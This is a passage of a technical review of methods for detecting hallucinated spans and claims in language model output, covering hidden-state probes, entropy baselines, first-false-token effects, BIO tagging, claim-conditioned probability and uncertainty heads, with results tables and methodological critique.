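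They compared these with several older methods. For token entropy, they also took the highest value in each entity. For semantic entropy in long text, they cut the answer just before the entity, had the model write ten short continuations, and measured how much the meanings varied. The table shows the AUROC for each method.

| Test set | Model | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
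|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
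| MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long text, the linear probe beats both kinds of entropy by more than 0.1. The probes do as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, even though HealthBench consists of medical questions and its prompts were not used in training. This is good evidence that the probes work on new subjects, at least when the same annotator supplies the labels.

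Both kinds of entropy measure uncertainty before a choice, while the probe reads states that include the chosen token, so part of its lead may come from having access to the detail it scores. Perplexity also depends on the chosen token. It was the best of the older methods for the 8B model on LongFact, at 0.760, but the linear probe still scored 0.09 higher.

The lead is less clear on short answers. With the 8B model, plain entropy does better than the linear probe on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy does slightly better on MATH. The TriviaQA test is also easier than it looks, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions where all five sampled answers were right or all five were wrong. This leaves out questions the model gets right only some of the time, where a detector would have to tell a correct answer from a lucky or unlucky guess.

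Even the best-scoring probes miss many errors in long text. When they wrongly flag 10% of the true entities on LongFact, the linear probes find 59% of the false ones for the 8B model and 65% for the 70B model. The LoRA probes find 68% and 72%. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

The LoRA adapters change the model's text as well as its hidden states. With the default settings, a judge model preferred the adapted 8B model's answers to the original's in only 34% of comparisons. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities raised this to 53%, and the AUROC on LongFact fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. But the LoRA probe still reads states that training has altered, so only the linear probe measures what a weighted sum of the original model's hidden states can detect.

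Obeso and colleagues also quoted a sentence from a model's own answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for this task raised it only slightly. Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results by asking about single claims with worked examples, so the prompting method may explain much of the difference.

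### A different unit on MATH

Unlike the other tests, the MATH test evaluates the probe on whole responses instead of entities. Solutions to mathematical problems have no names or dates to extract, so Obeso and colleagues take the highest probe score anywhere in the response and label the response only by whether its final answer is right. A model can make its mistake in the second line while the probe's highest score falls in the tenth, and this still counts as a success.

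The linear probes' scores of 0.845 and 0.864 show that training on names and dates produces a signal that is useful in mathematics. But the highest score tends to rise with the number of tokens read, and this effect is stronger over a whole solution than over a short entity. Harder problems probably have longer solutions and more wrong answers, so length may explain part of the result.

### From long answers to short ones and back

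Trivia questions come with their answers, so training a probe on them would avoid the large expense of labelling long answers with web searches, if the probe also worked on long text. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, training each probe on only one kind of text and varying the number of training answers.

Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on trivia when both were tested on trivia. When both were tested on long answers, the probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 below the others, however many training examples they had. Obeso and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to differences between the two kinds of data and conclude that probes need to be trained on long text. But the two training sets also use different label maps, which could by themselves produce some of the asymmetry.

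A trivia response has only one labelled span, the answer to the question. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the span is "Hartford", and "Connecticut" is background, labelled 0. Training on many such responses teaches a probe to give low scores to names that aren't the answer. In a biography, no single name is the answer, and the probe is tested on every name Claude extracted. A probe could have a good internal signal of falsehood and still fail on biographies because it has learned to ignore most names.

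The comparison also gives both probes the same number of answers but different numbers of labels. If each long answer contains 40 labelled entities, 1,000 long answers supply 40,000 labels, while 1,000 trivia answers supply 1,000. A fairer comparison would give both probes the same number of labels, although entities from one answer are less varied than entities from separate answers.

The two tests also define "false" differently. Trivia labels come from a comparison with the known answer, while the labels for long text also count details as false when Claude couldn't confirm them. Trivia training data has no examples labeled false only because they are obscure, so a probe trained on it loses points on the long test even where it is right about the facts. A probe trained on long text, meanwhile, is tested only on trivia questions that the model always or never gets right, which should be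 easy for any reasonable probe. An asymmetry could therefore appear even if both probes had learned the same signal.

Long answers also contain citations, quantities and false relations that trivia answers mostly lack, and their entities often follow hundreds of tokens of the model's own writing. An experimenter could separate these causes by training three probes on the same long answers. The first would use all the entity labels. The second would use one randomly chosen entity per answer and exclude all other tokens from the loss. The third would use that same entity but label all other tokens 0, as in trivia. Comparing the first two would show the effect of having fewer labels, and comparing the last two would show the effect of labelling the other tokens 0.

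### Reading text that another model wrote

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then tested every probe on all five models' answers. Testing a probe on another model's answers usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

An observer model did not write the text, so its activations contain no direct trace of the writing model's uncertainty between, for example, two years. The small loss in performance suggests that this uncertainty contributes little to the score. The observer could be relying on its own knowledge of the subject or on gaps in that knowledge, since models trained on similar text tend to have similar gaps. It could also have learned which details models tend to invent and which Claude tends to mark. The labels for all five models came from the same annotation method, so the annotator's habits could transfer between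 models as easily as a signal of whether a claim is true.

Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text, and smaller models' errors were easier for every probe to detect. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a large model's correct facts. They also point out that the larger models had larger adapters, which may account for part of their advantage.

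Which model wrote the training text also matters little. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own. A builder can therefore reuse labelled answers from one model instead of paying for new annotations.

### A softer version of the maximum

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (December 2025) uses the same annotation method but replaces the linear probe with a small multilayer neural network. Its loss also includes a term for whole spans, but that term uses an average weighted heavily toward high-scoring tokens instead of the maximum.

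A simple way to do this is to average the token scores before σ is applied, using their softmax as weights, and then apply σ to the result. With the useful probe's scores for "born in 2002" (.05, .05, .10 and .80 after σ), the last token gets 95% of the weight and the span scores .77, close to the maximum of .80. An unweighted average would give .16. Unlike the maximum, the weighted average lets every token in the span influence training a little, so the probe depends less on which token happens to score highest when training starts.

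The loss also includes a focal loss on individual tokens, which reduces the influence of tokens that the probe already classifies easily. A sparsity term discourages high scores on many tokens at once, and another term penalises changes to the language model's own probabilities.

According to the paper, replacing a linear probe with the neural probe on Qwen2.5-7B raised the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.953 on LongFact and from 0.834 to 0.922 on TriviaQA. These figures are doubtful because each probe's reported AUROC matches its accuracy to four decimal places on all four test sets, which would be an extraordinary coincidence.

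The figures appear to be accuracies, judging by the other numbers. Accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall together determine the share of tokens that are false. On HealthBench, this share comes out at 2.9% for both probes, and the two results should match if the reported accuracy is genuine. A detector that never flagged anything would then be right about 97.1% of the tokens, more than either the linear probe (96.5%) or the neural one (95.5%). Such a small share of false tokens also suggests that the test included background tokens, although the paper defines the task over annotated ones.

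Recall at a 10% false-positive rate is a safer measure. The neural probe's recall is higher than the linear probe's by 0.013 on LongFact, 0.029 on an augmented version of LongFact and 0.035 on HealthBench. On TriviaQA, the linear probe reaches 0.173 and the neural probe 0.689, but the linear result is so low that something other than the probe's linearity may be the cause. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.765 on their own trivia test. The two results can't be compared directly, because one paper scores individual tokens and the other scores each answer by its highest-scoring token.

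*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* reports results from training without the span term, a test that Obeso and colleagues left out. Recall fell by 0.171, while the figure reported as AUROC fell by only 0.013, so the span term seems to help most with the highest-scoring tokens, which decide what a detector flags. Removing the penalty on changes to the language model also lowered recall, by 0.055. But the paper describes the language model as frozen during training, so that penalty should always be zero and removing it should make no difference. Unless the model did change, differences of about 0.05 between training runs may be due to chance.

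## The first false token compared with the tokens that follow it

The span-maximum loss rewards a probe for a high score anywhere in a false span. Token probabilities suggest that the first false token should often be the easiest to catch. In *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied summaries in which people had marked the unsupported spans. They used Flan-T5 XL to calculate the probability of each token, given the document and the summary so far. The first token of a false span had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for tokens outside such spans. Other models had written the summaries, so the drop appears even when the model calculating the probabilities didn't write the text.

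In their example, a document describes someone's life with a dog and mentions no place. A summary of it begins "I live in". The word "in" isn't itself false, but the next word now almost has to be a place. Each candidate gets a low probability because nothing in the document points to one place over another. Their program then deletes "in" and tries another word, which leads to "I live with my dog".

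### Detecting each token of a false span

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tracked the signal across whole spans. They used RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 responses based on supplied documents, with false spans marked character by character (Ogasa and Arase, 2025, *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*). They selected the responses of four open models (Mistral-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Llama-2-chat), which contain 6,857 false spans. They ran each response back through the model that wrote it to recover the logits, the raw scores used to compute token probabilities.

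They then grouped the false tokens by their position in the span. The median span has six to eight tokens, depending on the model, so they concentrated on the first nine positions. For each position, they calculated how well entropy, perplexity and several other signals separate the false tokens from tokens outside false spans.

At the first token of a false span, entropy and perplexity reached an AUROC close to 0.8 for all four models. At later tokens in the span, every signal scored only slightly above 0.5. The pattern was the same for the first, second and later false spans in a response.

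This drop matters for any detector tested with copied labels. A token-level AUROC is the average of the AUROCs that each false token would get against the same true tokens. If the first token of a seven-token span gets 0.80 and the other six get 0.52, the overall AUROC is (0.80 + 6 × 0.52)/7, or 0.56, which is close to chance even though the first token carries a useful signal.

When Snel and Oh calculated AUROC separately within each response, the average again fell after the first false token, but the results for that first token varied widely. Some of this variation is unavoidable because 552 of the 1,012 Llama-2-7B responses with a false span have only one, and therefore only one first false token. The AUROC for such a response is the share of its true tokens that score lower than that token, so an unusual score for that token can change the AUROC completely.

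### Why the rest of a false name looks normal

Suppose the model doesn't know who taught Elsa Marenholt and invents the name "Nils Aspelund". The table gives hypothetical probabilities for the four tokens. In this example, 20 first names are equally likely after "under", five surnames are equally likely after "Nils", and each later choice is between two tokens.

| Token written | State that gives its probability | Probability | Entropy |
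|---|---|---|---|
| Nils | "under" | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Asp | "Nils" | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| el | "Asp" | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| und | "el" | 0.99 | 0.1 |

The model has little information for choosing the start of the name, but after "Asp" it only has to complete a familiar surname. The last two tokens are as predictable as they would be in a true sentence about a real Nils Aspelund. Snel and Oh call the later tokens "conditional" because the model generates them from the false text already written.

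As the second column shows, the entropy at "Nils" comes from the state at "under", which lies outside the false span. Labeling background tokens 0 would therefore train a probe to treat the most uncertain state in the sentence as true.

A probe can read the states at "under" and "Nils" together. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) checks text written by models that also process images. Its detector joins each token's hidden state in an observer model to the previous token's state. The paper reports that including the previous token helped consistently, although the choice of layer mattered more.

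### True names also start with uncertainty

A weakness of the AUROC near 0.8 is that the true tokens in the comparison include many that are easy to predict, such as "the", "of" and the later parts of true names. The first token of a false name may stand out simply because it starts a name. Yeh and colleagues found that correct names in lists of films can have high entropy too.

The position of a token in its phrase could in principle account for the whole result. Suppose a signal is 1 at the start of every phrase and 0 elsewhere, and 40% of true tokens start a phrase. If every false span also starts a phrase, its first token scores higher than 60% of true tokens and ties with the rest. The AUROC is then 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80, although the signal carries no information about truth.

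Snel and Oh compared the token probabilities in false spans with those in two other groups, tokens from responses with no false span and tokens that come before the first false span. They sorted the tokens in these two groups by position in the response and used low percentiles for the comparison. A 10th percentile of 0.1, for example, means that a tenth of the tokens had a probability of 0.1 or less. First false tokens consistently had lower percentiles than later false tokens, and Snel and Oh treat this pattern as specific to false spans.

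But the fifth token of a response can be anything, so this control doesn't compare the start of a false name with the start of a true one. They also had to leave out the first token of each response because its logits differ from those of later tokens whether it is true or false, which suggests that beginnings are unusual in general. A stronger control would match each false span with a true span of the same kind and compare their first tokens.

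Short answers come closer to such a control. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections, PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence at the first token of the answer itself, after any opening such as "Answer:", as

confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

where H is the entropy over the 100 most probable tokens. Two equally likely tokens give 1 − 0.69/4.61, or 0.85, and 100 equally likely ones give 0. Here the first tokens of wrong answers compete only with the first tokens of right answers. The AUROC averaged 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA. Over both, the average was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a method that samples ten more answers and measures how far they agree in meaning.

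So entropy at the first token carries information about errors, beyond marking where an answer begins. Some of that information probably reflects how hard the question is, as with Orgad and colleagues' probes at the end of the question. Gabriel and Wang warn that their measure will miss errors the model is confident about and may not work on long text.

Gabriel and Wang also define "false" differently from RAGTruth. They compare each answer with the known one, whereas RAGTruth's annotators compared each response with a supplied document, so a true fact that the document doesn't mention can count as false. A model may have learned such a fact well in training, and the fact's first token would then have low entropy. The RAGTruth curve therefore may not apply to a biography written without a source document.

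### Tagging beginnings and continuations separately

Snel and Oh left hidden states to future work. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers on hidden states to tag each token as the beginning of a false span, inside one, or outside. This tagging scheme, common in other language tasks, gives the first token of a false span a different tag from the rest.

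They tested it on answers from three models. SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion) answered questions from the PsiloQA collection, and the Mistral-7B-Instruct answers came from the question-answering part of RAGTruth. For SmolLM2, they generated new answers without supplying any documents and marked whatever contradicted the reference answer or introduced invented names.

Their simplest classifier is a small neural network that reads one token at a time, using states from ten places in the model. The table gives its F1 for each tag. The last column, calculated from the token counts, gives the F1 a program would get on the "inside" tag if it assigned that tag to every token.

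| Model that wrote the text | False spans in the test | Average length | F1, beginning | F1, inside | F1, "inside" for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 265 | 12 tokens | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| TinyLlama | 707 | 27 tokens | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 57 | 12 tokens | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

F1 depends heavily on how common a tag is. This may partly explain why beginnings have lower F1 scores than continuations, even though Snel and Oh found beginnings easier to detect. More than half of the tokens in TinyLlama's answers are inside a false span, so an F1 of 0.80 is only slightly better than tagging everything. By contrast, beginnings make up only 2.4% of SmolLM2's tokens and 0.5% of Mistral's.

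AUROC, which doesn't depend on these shares, reverses the order. On SmolLM2's answers, the same network scored 0.900 for beginnings and 0.716 for continuations. Gupta and Buscaldi also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flags that are right across all thresholds. The network got 0.330 for beginnings and 0.460 for continuations, while random scores would get 0.024 and 0.266. The network therefore did nearly fourteen times as well as chance on beginnings, but less than twice as well on continuations.

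A detector with an AUROC of 0.900 still raises many false alarms when its target is this rare. SmolLM2's test answers contain only 265 first false tokens, and wrongly flagging a tenth of the other tokens would produce about 1,070 false alarms.

*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) had the same difficulty with similar tags on another dataset, ReFact. The best F1 was 0.35. All the detectors were 95% to 96% accurate, but only 4% of the tokens were false, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been about as accurate.

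To use token order, Gupta and Buscaldi added networks that read the whole answer in both directions, followed by a step that rules out impossible tag sequences, such as "inside" with no "beginning" before it. On SmolLM2's answers, that step raised precision for "beginning" tags from 0.29 to 0.42 but cut recall from 0.40 to 0.24. These versions use later text to tag earlier tokens, so they can't flag a false name as the model writes it.

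#### How far the two results agree

Hidden states and output probabilities both detect the first false token better than the ones that follow it. On the later tokens, hidden states reach an AUROC of 0.716, while Snel and Oh's result for output probabilities is just above 0.5, though the models and texts differ. Such a difference would make sense because the state at "und" can draw on the whole of "Nils Aspelund" and the sentence before it, while the probability of "und" mostly reflects how the surname is spelled.

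The first token of a false span may again be easier to detect than later ones partly because of the tokens it is compared with. The classifier has to separate first tokens from all others, including function words and later tokens in false spans, so it would do quite well just by recognising where new details start.

Position could also help it. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) scored objects named in image captions only by how far into the caption each appeared. This method rivalled detectors that use the model's internal signals, and was the best or second-best for some models. Gupta and Buscaldi don't report a position-only baseline.

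For hidden states, experiments that compare right and wrong answers at the same position give the opposite order. Orgad and colleagues' probes did better at the last token of the exact answer than at its first, and a last-token probe also beat a first-token one in Niu and colleagues' tests. These results are compatible with the 0.900 because they come from tests of whether a given detail is false, while the 0.900 comes from a test of where a false detail starts.

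The figures are also unstable. When Gupta and Buscaldi replaced their selected layers with randomly chosen ones, the simple network's AUROC for beginnings fell from 0.900 to 0.854, but its F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.44. Each result comes from a single training run. Gupta and Buscaldi's version of Ogasa and Arase's detector, which uses attention patterns instead of hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.931.

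On RAGTruth, other probes have found a much weaker signal. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* tested a network that reads Mistral-7B's hidden states in sequence. It outperformed the paper's linear probes but reached an AUROC of only about 0.63 over all tokens. The paper's detector without hidden states reached 0.770 to 0.833, and adding them lowered this to between 0.748 and 0.793. The test didn't separate first tokens from later ones, so the overall scores could hide a strong signal at the start of each span.

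### The writing model and an outside reader

Gupta and Buscaldi also passed the finished answers through other models and trained classifiers on those models' states. On SmolLM2's answers, the simple network's F1 for beginnings rose from 0.35 with SmolLM2's own states to 0.39 with Qwen-1.5B, 0.45 with a Gemma 4 model and 0.48 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

These observers are more capable than SmolLM2, so they may simply have more factual knowledge. To test this, Gupta and Buscaldi ran SmolLM2 on answers generated by the larger Mistral-7B. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for beginnings, where random scores would get 0.005.

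| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Both directions | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Both directions, impossible sequences ruled out | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention added | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| Based on BERT, a pretrained language model | 0.043 | 0.079 |

SmolLM2's states do better with three of the five classifiers, but the test contains only 57 beginnings and each figure comes from one run. Gupta and Buscaldi call the evidence preliminary. It supports the view that a smaller observer model can do about as well as the model that wrote the text, but it doesn't establish that observers do better. Obeso and colleagues likewise found only small losses when they used their probes on other models' answers.

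Gupta and Buscaldi mark false spans by character and then assign the tags separately for each tokeniser, because the models split text into different tokens. The token tagged "beginning" can therefore contain more of the same error for one model than for another.

### An early test on spans

Some of these questions go back to *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), one of the first attempts to find false spans with probes. The study had Llama-2-13B summarise news articles, continue conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change for the text to match its source. A token counted as false if at least two of three annotators marked it.

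One set of probes read the state at each token, and another took a learned weighted average of the states up to that token. CH-Wang and colleagues measured how much of each marked span the probe covered and how much of each flagged span was marked, and combined the two into an F1 score. On summaries, the best probe scored 0.55, an expert annotator 0.40 and tuned random guessing 0.31. On restaurants, the scores were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.13. On conversations, they were 0.81, 0.84 and 0.75, so guessing would achieve most of the probe's high score.

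This measure depends on how much of a span the probe flags, so it would hide a strong signal at the first token. A probe that flagged only the first token of every seven-token false span would find every error with no false alarms, but its token-level recall would be 1/7 and its F1 0.25. Taking the maximum score in each span would give the same probe a perfect result.

CH-Wang and colleagues also compared errors in the model's own text with constructed ones. For summaries, people had edited human-written text to make it false. For the other two tasks, the researchers usually kept a human-written response and changed the source so that the two no longer matched. The table gives F1 for deciding whether a whole response contains an error.

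| Task | Guessing, model-written text | Trained on constructed errors, tested on model-written text | Trained and tested on model-written text | Trained and tested on constructed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Conversations | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Probes trained on constructed errors did very well on other constructed errors but much worse on the model's own mistakes. For restaurants, they did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that the model didn't generate the false words in a constructed example and may give them a low probability, even when it would have written the right ones. In its own text, it has usually given the false word a reasonable probability. A detector trained on inserted errors can learn to detect low-probability words and then fail on fluent mistakes.

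The choice of which model to probe mattered less. On text generated by Llama-2 13B, probes on the 7B and 70B versions performed about as well as probes on the 13B model itself.

The annotators were told to mark the smallest span, but they often disagreed about where it started and ended. In one restaurant description, one annotator marked "high rated" and another only "high". Such disagreements affect any analysis of first tokens, because if someone marks "in 1964" instead of "1964", the preposition "in" is counted as the first false token, and the measured difference between first and later tokens shrinks.

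### When the last token carries the error

In Obeso and colleagues' example "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. Both this example and the seemingly contrary pattern in RAGTruth follow from where the model has several likely continuations. For Marenholt's birth year, suppose the model gives "19" a probability of 0.99 after "born in Bergen in", and then gives ten endings equal probability. The entropy is about 0.1 at "19" and 2.3 at "64". It peaks at the last token of the year because the likely years differ only there.

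The useful position to read is the first token where the false text differs from the correct text. In an invented name, this is usually the first token. If the model writes "Karl Lindgren" instead of "Karl Lindqvist", it could be the third, after "Karl" and "Lind".

The point where a summary departs from its source also depends on the kind of error. If the summary adds a detail that isn't in the source, it departs where the addition starts. If it copies a sentence correctly except for one number, it departs at that number, which may be late in the marked span. RAGTruth labels these two kinds of error separately, but Snel and Oh combined them, so we can't tell from their averages whether the first-token pattern holds for both.

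For a probe on hidden states, the first false token is the earliest position where the state includes the wrong choice. Later states may work better if the detail takes several tokens to complete, as Orgad and colleagues' results suggest. If the model learned a wrong birth year in training, the false token "64" may be almost certain. Entropy would then be low at every token of the year, and a detector would need another signal.

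Taking the maximum over a span covers departures that come early or late in it, but leaves out the state just before the span. A detector that relies on the model's uncertainty about the first token should therefore start reading one token earlier.

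## Pooling over the tokens that belong to a claim

A false name or date occupies one run of tokens, but a claim's words can be scattered through a sentence and shared with other claims. To score claims in the original answer, a detector needs a mapping from each claim to its tokens and a way to handle tokens that belong to more than one claim.

### One sentence, three claims

The sentence about Elsa Marenholt makes three claims, about her birthplace, birth year and teacher, and only the year is false. The table copies each claim's label to the tokens that belong to that claim and marks the other tokens with a dash.

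| Claim | She | was | born | in | Bergen | in | 19 | 64 | and | studied | under | Karl | Lind | qvist | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Birth year | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Teacher | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The phrase "in Bergen" interrupts the tokens of the year claim. "She", "was" and "born" each get contradictory labels, so no probe that reads one token at a time can match every label.

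A probe that fits this sentence as closely as possible gives each token the average of its labels, which is 1/3 for "She" and 1/2 for "was" and "born". Averaging these scores over each claim's tokens gives 0.72 for the year, 0.27 for the birthplace and 0.06 for the teacher. The incorrect year scores highest, as it should, but the correct birthplace scores almost five times as high as the correct teacher, mainly because it shares "was born" with the year.

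Yeh and colleagues avoided the conflict by counting shared words as true. Another solution is to label only claims, so that "She", which contributes to three claims, needs no label of its own. The detector combines the signals from a claim's tokens and then calculates one score, which is compared with the claim's label during training.

The claims' inputs still overlap. The average for the birthplace claim covers five hidden states, and three of them are also in the average for the year claim, so only the remaining tokens distinguish the two claims.

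### Multiplying the probabilities of a claim's words

An early system for scoring claims this way uses the model's output probabilities and no hidden states. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, had GPT-4 split biographies into claims and mapped the words of each claim back to the text. They couldn't match about 5% of claims for Vicuna-13B, mostly because the claim contained words that weren't in the biography or GPT-4 gave no answer. They excluded these claims from the experiments.

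The simplest score multiplies the probabilities of the claim's words and subtracts the result from 1. But a word can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to truth. After "She was born in", suppose the model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.5, "1964" 0.4 and "Oslo" 0.1. Choosing "1964" would start a different claim, and only "Oslo" would contradict the birthplace. Fadeeva and colleagues' method, Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), leaves out alternatives like "1964":

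CCP(word) = P(same meaning) / P(same meaning or contradiction)

"Bergen" gets 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. A small model trained to detect entailment and contradiction sorts the ten most probable alternatives for each word. Function words such as "in" automatically get a value of 1. The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its words' values.

Knowing which words belong to the claim also helps with this sorting. The entailment model receives only the claim's words up to the word in question. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave it the whole sentence up to that word instead, AUROC fell by more than 0.07, presumably because other claims interfered with the comparison.

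If three claims all contain the same name, multiplying by its value scales all three products equally and can't change their order. But the product also falls as claims get longer. Three content words at 0.9 each give an uncertainty (one minus the product) of 0.27, and six give 0.47. Fadeeva and colleagues tried the average, the minimum and a length-adjusted product, and all did slightly worse than the plain product.

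With FActScore's verdicts as labels, CCP's AUROC on English biographies from four models was 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the plain product of probabilities. On 100 Vicuna claims labelled by people, CCP's AUROC was 0.78 and FActScore's was 0.72. CCP scored higher without access to Wikipedia, which FActScore uses, but with only 100 claims the gap could easily be chance. FActScore also gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which produce many ties and tend to lower AUROC.

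The system highlights the tokens of unreliable claims unless they also belong to a reliable one. If it flagged only Marenholt's birth year, the reader would see "in 1964" highlighted but not "She was born". This rule resolves the overlap in most sentences, but it would hide an error whose words all belong to reliable claims too.

### A negative result on LongFact

CCP's corrections seem to matter, because uncorrected probabilities can carry almost no signal in long answers. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 200 LongFact prompts. They checked the claims by web search, found 2,394 true and 223 false, and compared the false ones with 223 randomly chosen true ones.

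Qin and colleagues averaged the tokens' probabilities or entropies over each claim in several ways, including using only the one, three or five most uncertain tokens. None of the averages separated true from false claims reliably better than guessing. Restricting them to tokens of named entities didn't help either, so function words can't fully explain the failure. They suggest that these numbers measure the model's confidence in its wording rather than in the fact.

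Several features of the pilot could also hide a real signal:

- Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself judged whether the search results supported each claim. Because false claims were rare, wrongly flagging just 4% of the true ones would make nearly half of the 223 "false" claims true.
- With 223 claims in each group, chance typically moves an AUROC by about 0.03, so a weak signal of 0.55 would be hard to distinguish from guessing.
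- The description leaves open whether the probabilities come from the original answer or from the step that extracts the claims. In the extraction step the model has the answer in front of it, so its probabilities would mostly reflect how easy the text is to copy.

Another explanation is that correct names can also have high entropy, as Yeh and colleagues found. In a claim with several names, the most uncertain token may be the start of a correct name.

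Qin and colleagues' negative result for "internal states", by which they mean probabilities and entropy, doesn't extend to hidden states. In a separate experiment on claims labelled in the same way, they placed each claim in a true-or-false question and trained a small neural network on the resulting hidden states. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true claims and on false ones, was 74.4% on LongFact, where guessing gives 50% and asking the model gave 69.9%. However, the network trained on LongFact scored 71.1% on biographies, where asking the model gave 72.3%.

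### Marking a claim's tokens for a small transformer

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, replaced fixed formulas with a trained detector that they call an uncertainty head. It scores one claim at a time:

1. For each token of the answer, a program collects the attention weights between that token and the few tokens before it, plus the logarithms of the highest output probabilities.
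2. A small network compresses these numbers into a shorter list.
3. The head adds one learned vector to every token inside the claim and a different one to every token outside it.
4. A small transformer mixes information between the tokens.
5. The head averages the transformer's outputs over the claim's tokens, and a classifier turns the average into a probability that the claim is false.

An attention weight measures how much one position draws on another. Step 1 would give 2,048 weights per token for Mistral-7B, using a window of two earlier tokens and all 32 layers with 32 attention heads each.

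The markers in step 3 handle both gaps and overlap. They can mark tokens 1–3 and 6–8 without marking "in Bergen". The token "She" has the same marker for all three claims about Marenholt, but the markers on the other tokens differ, so step 4 can produce a different output for "She" in each claim. A plain average of hidden states would use the same state for "She" in all three.

#### Labels and results

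Shelmanov and colleagues trained the head for Mistral-7B on 57,671 claims from 3,300 biographies. GPT-4o extracted the claims and, after writing out its reasoning, labelled each one supported, unsupported or unknown. The procedure has no search step, so the labels depend on what GPT-4o learned in training. GPT-4o labelled the test claims the same way, so the results measure agreement with its labels.

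The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on the biographies and on seven subjects that weren't in the training data. The hidden-states column gives results for SAPLMA, an older detector that scores each token with a small neural network and averages the scores over the claim.

| Subject | Random scores | CCP | Hidden states, averaged scores | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
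| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

The uncertainty head outperforms the other methods on every subject except landmarks. Its scores are lower outside biographies, but false claims are also rarer there, which lowers this measure too, so the drop doesn't show how much worse the head transfers. An AUROC for each subject would separate the two effects, but Shelmanov and colleagues don't report one.

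Adding the other subjects to the biographies in the training data raised scores on the held-out subject by at most 0.02. The added data was about 14,500 claims, a quarter of the number from biographies. A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English biographies, also worked in other languages. It scored 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, compared with 0.34, 0.23 and 0.15 for random scores.

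#### Attention compared with hidden states

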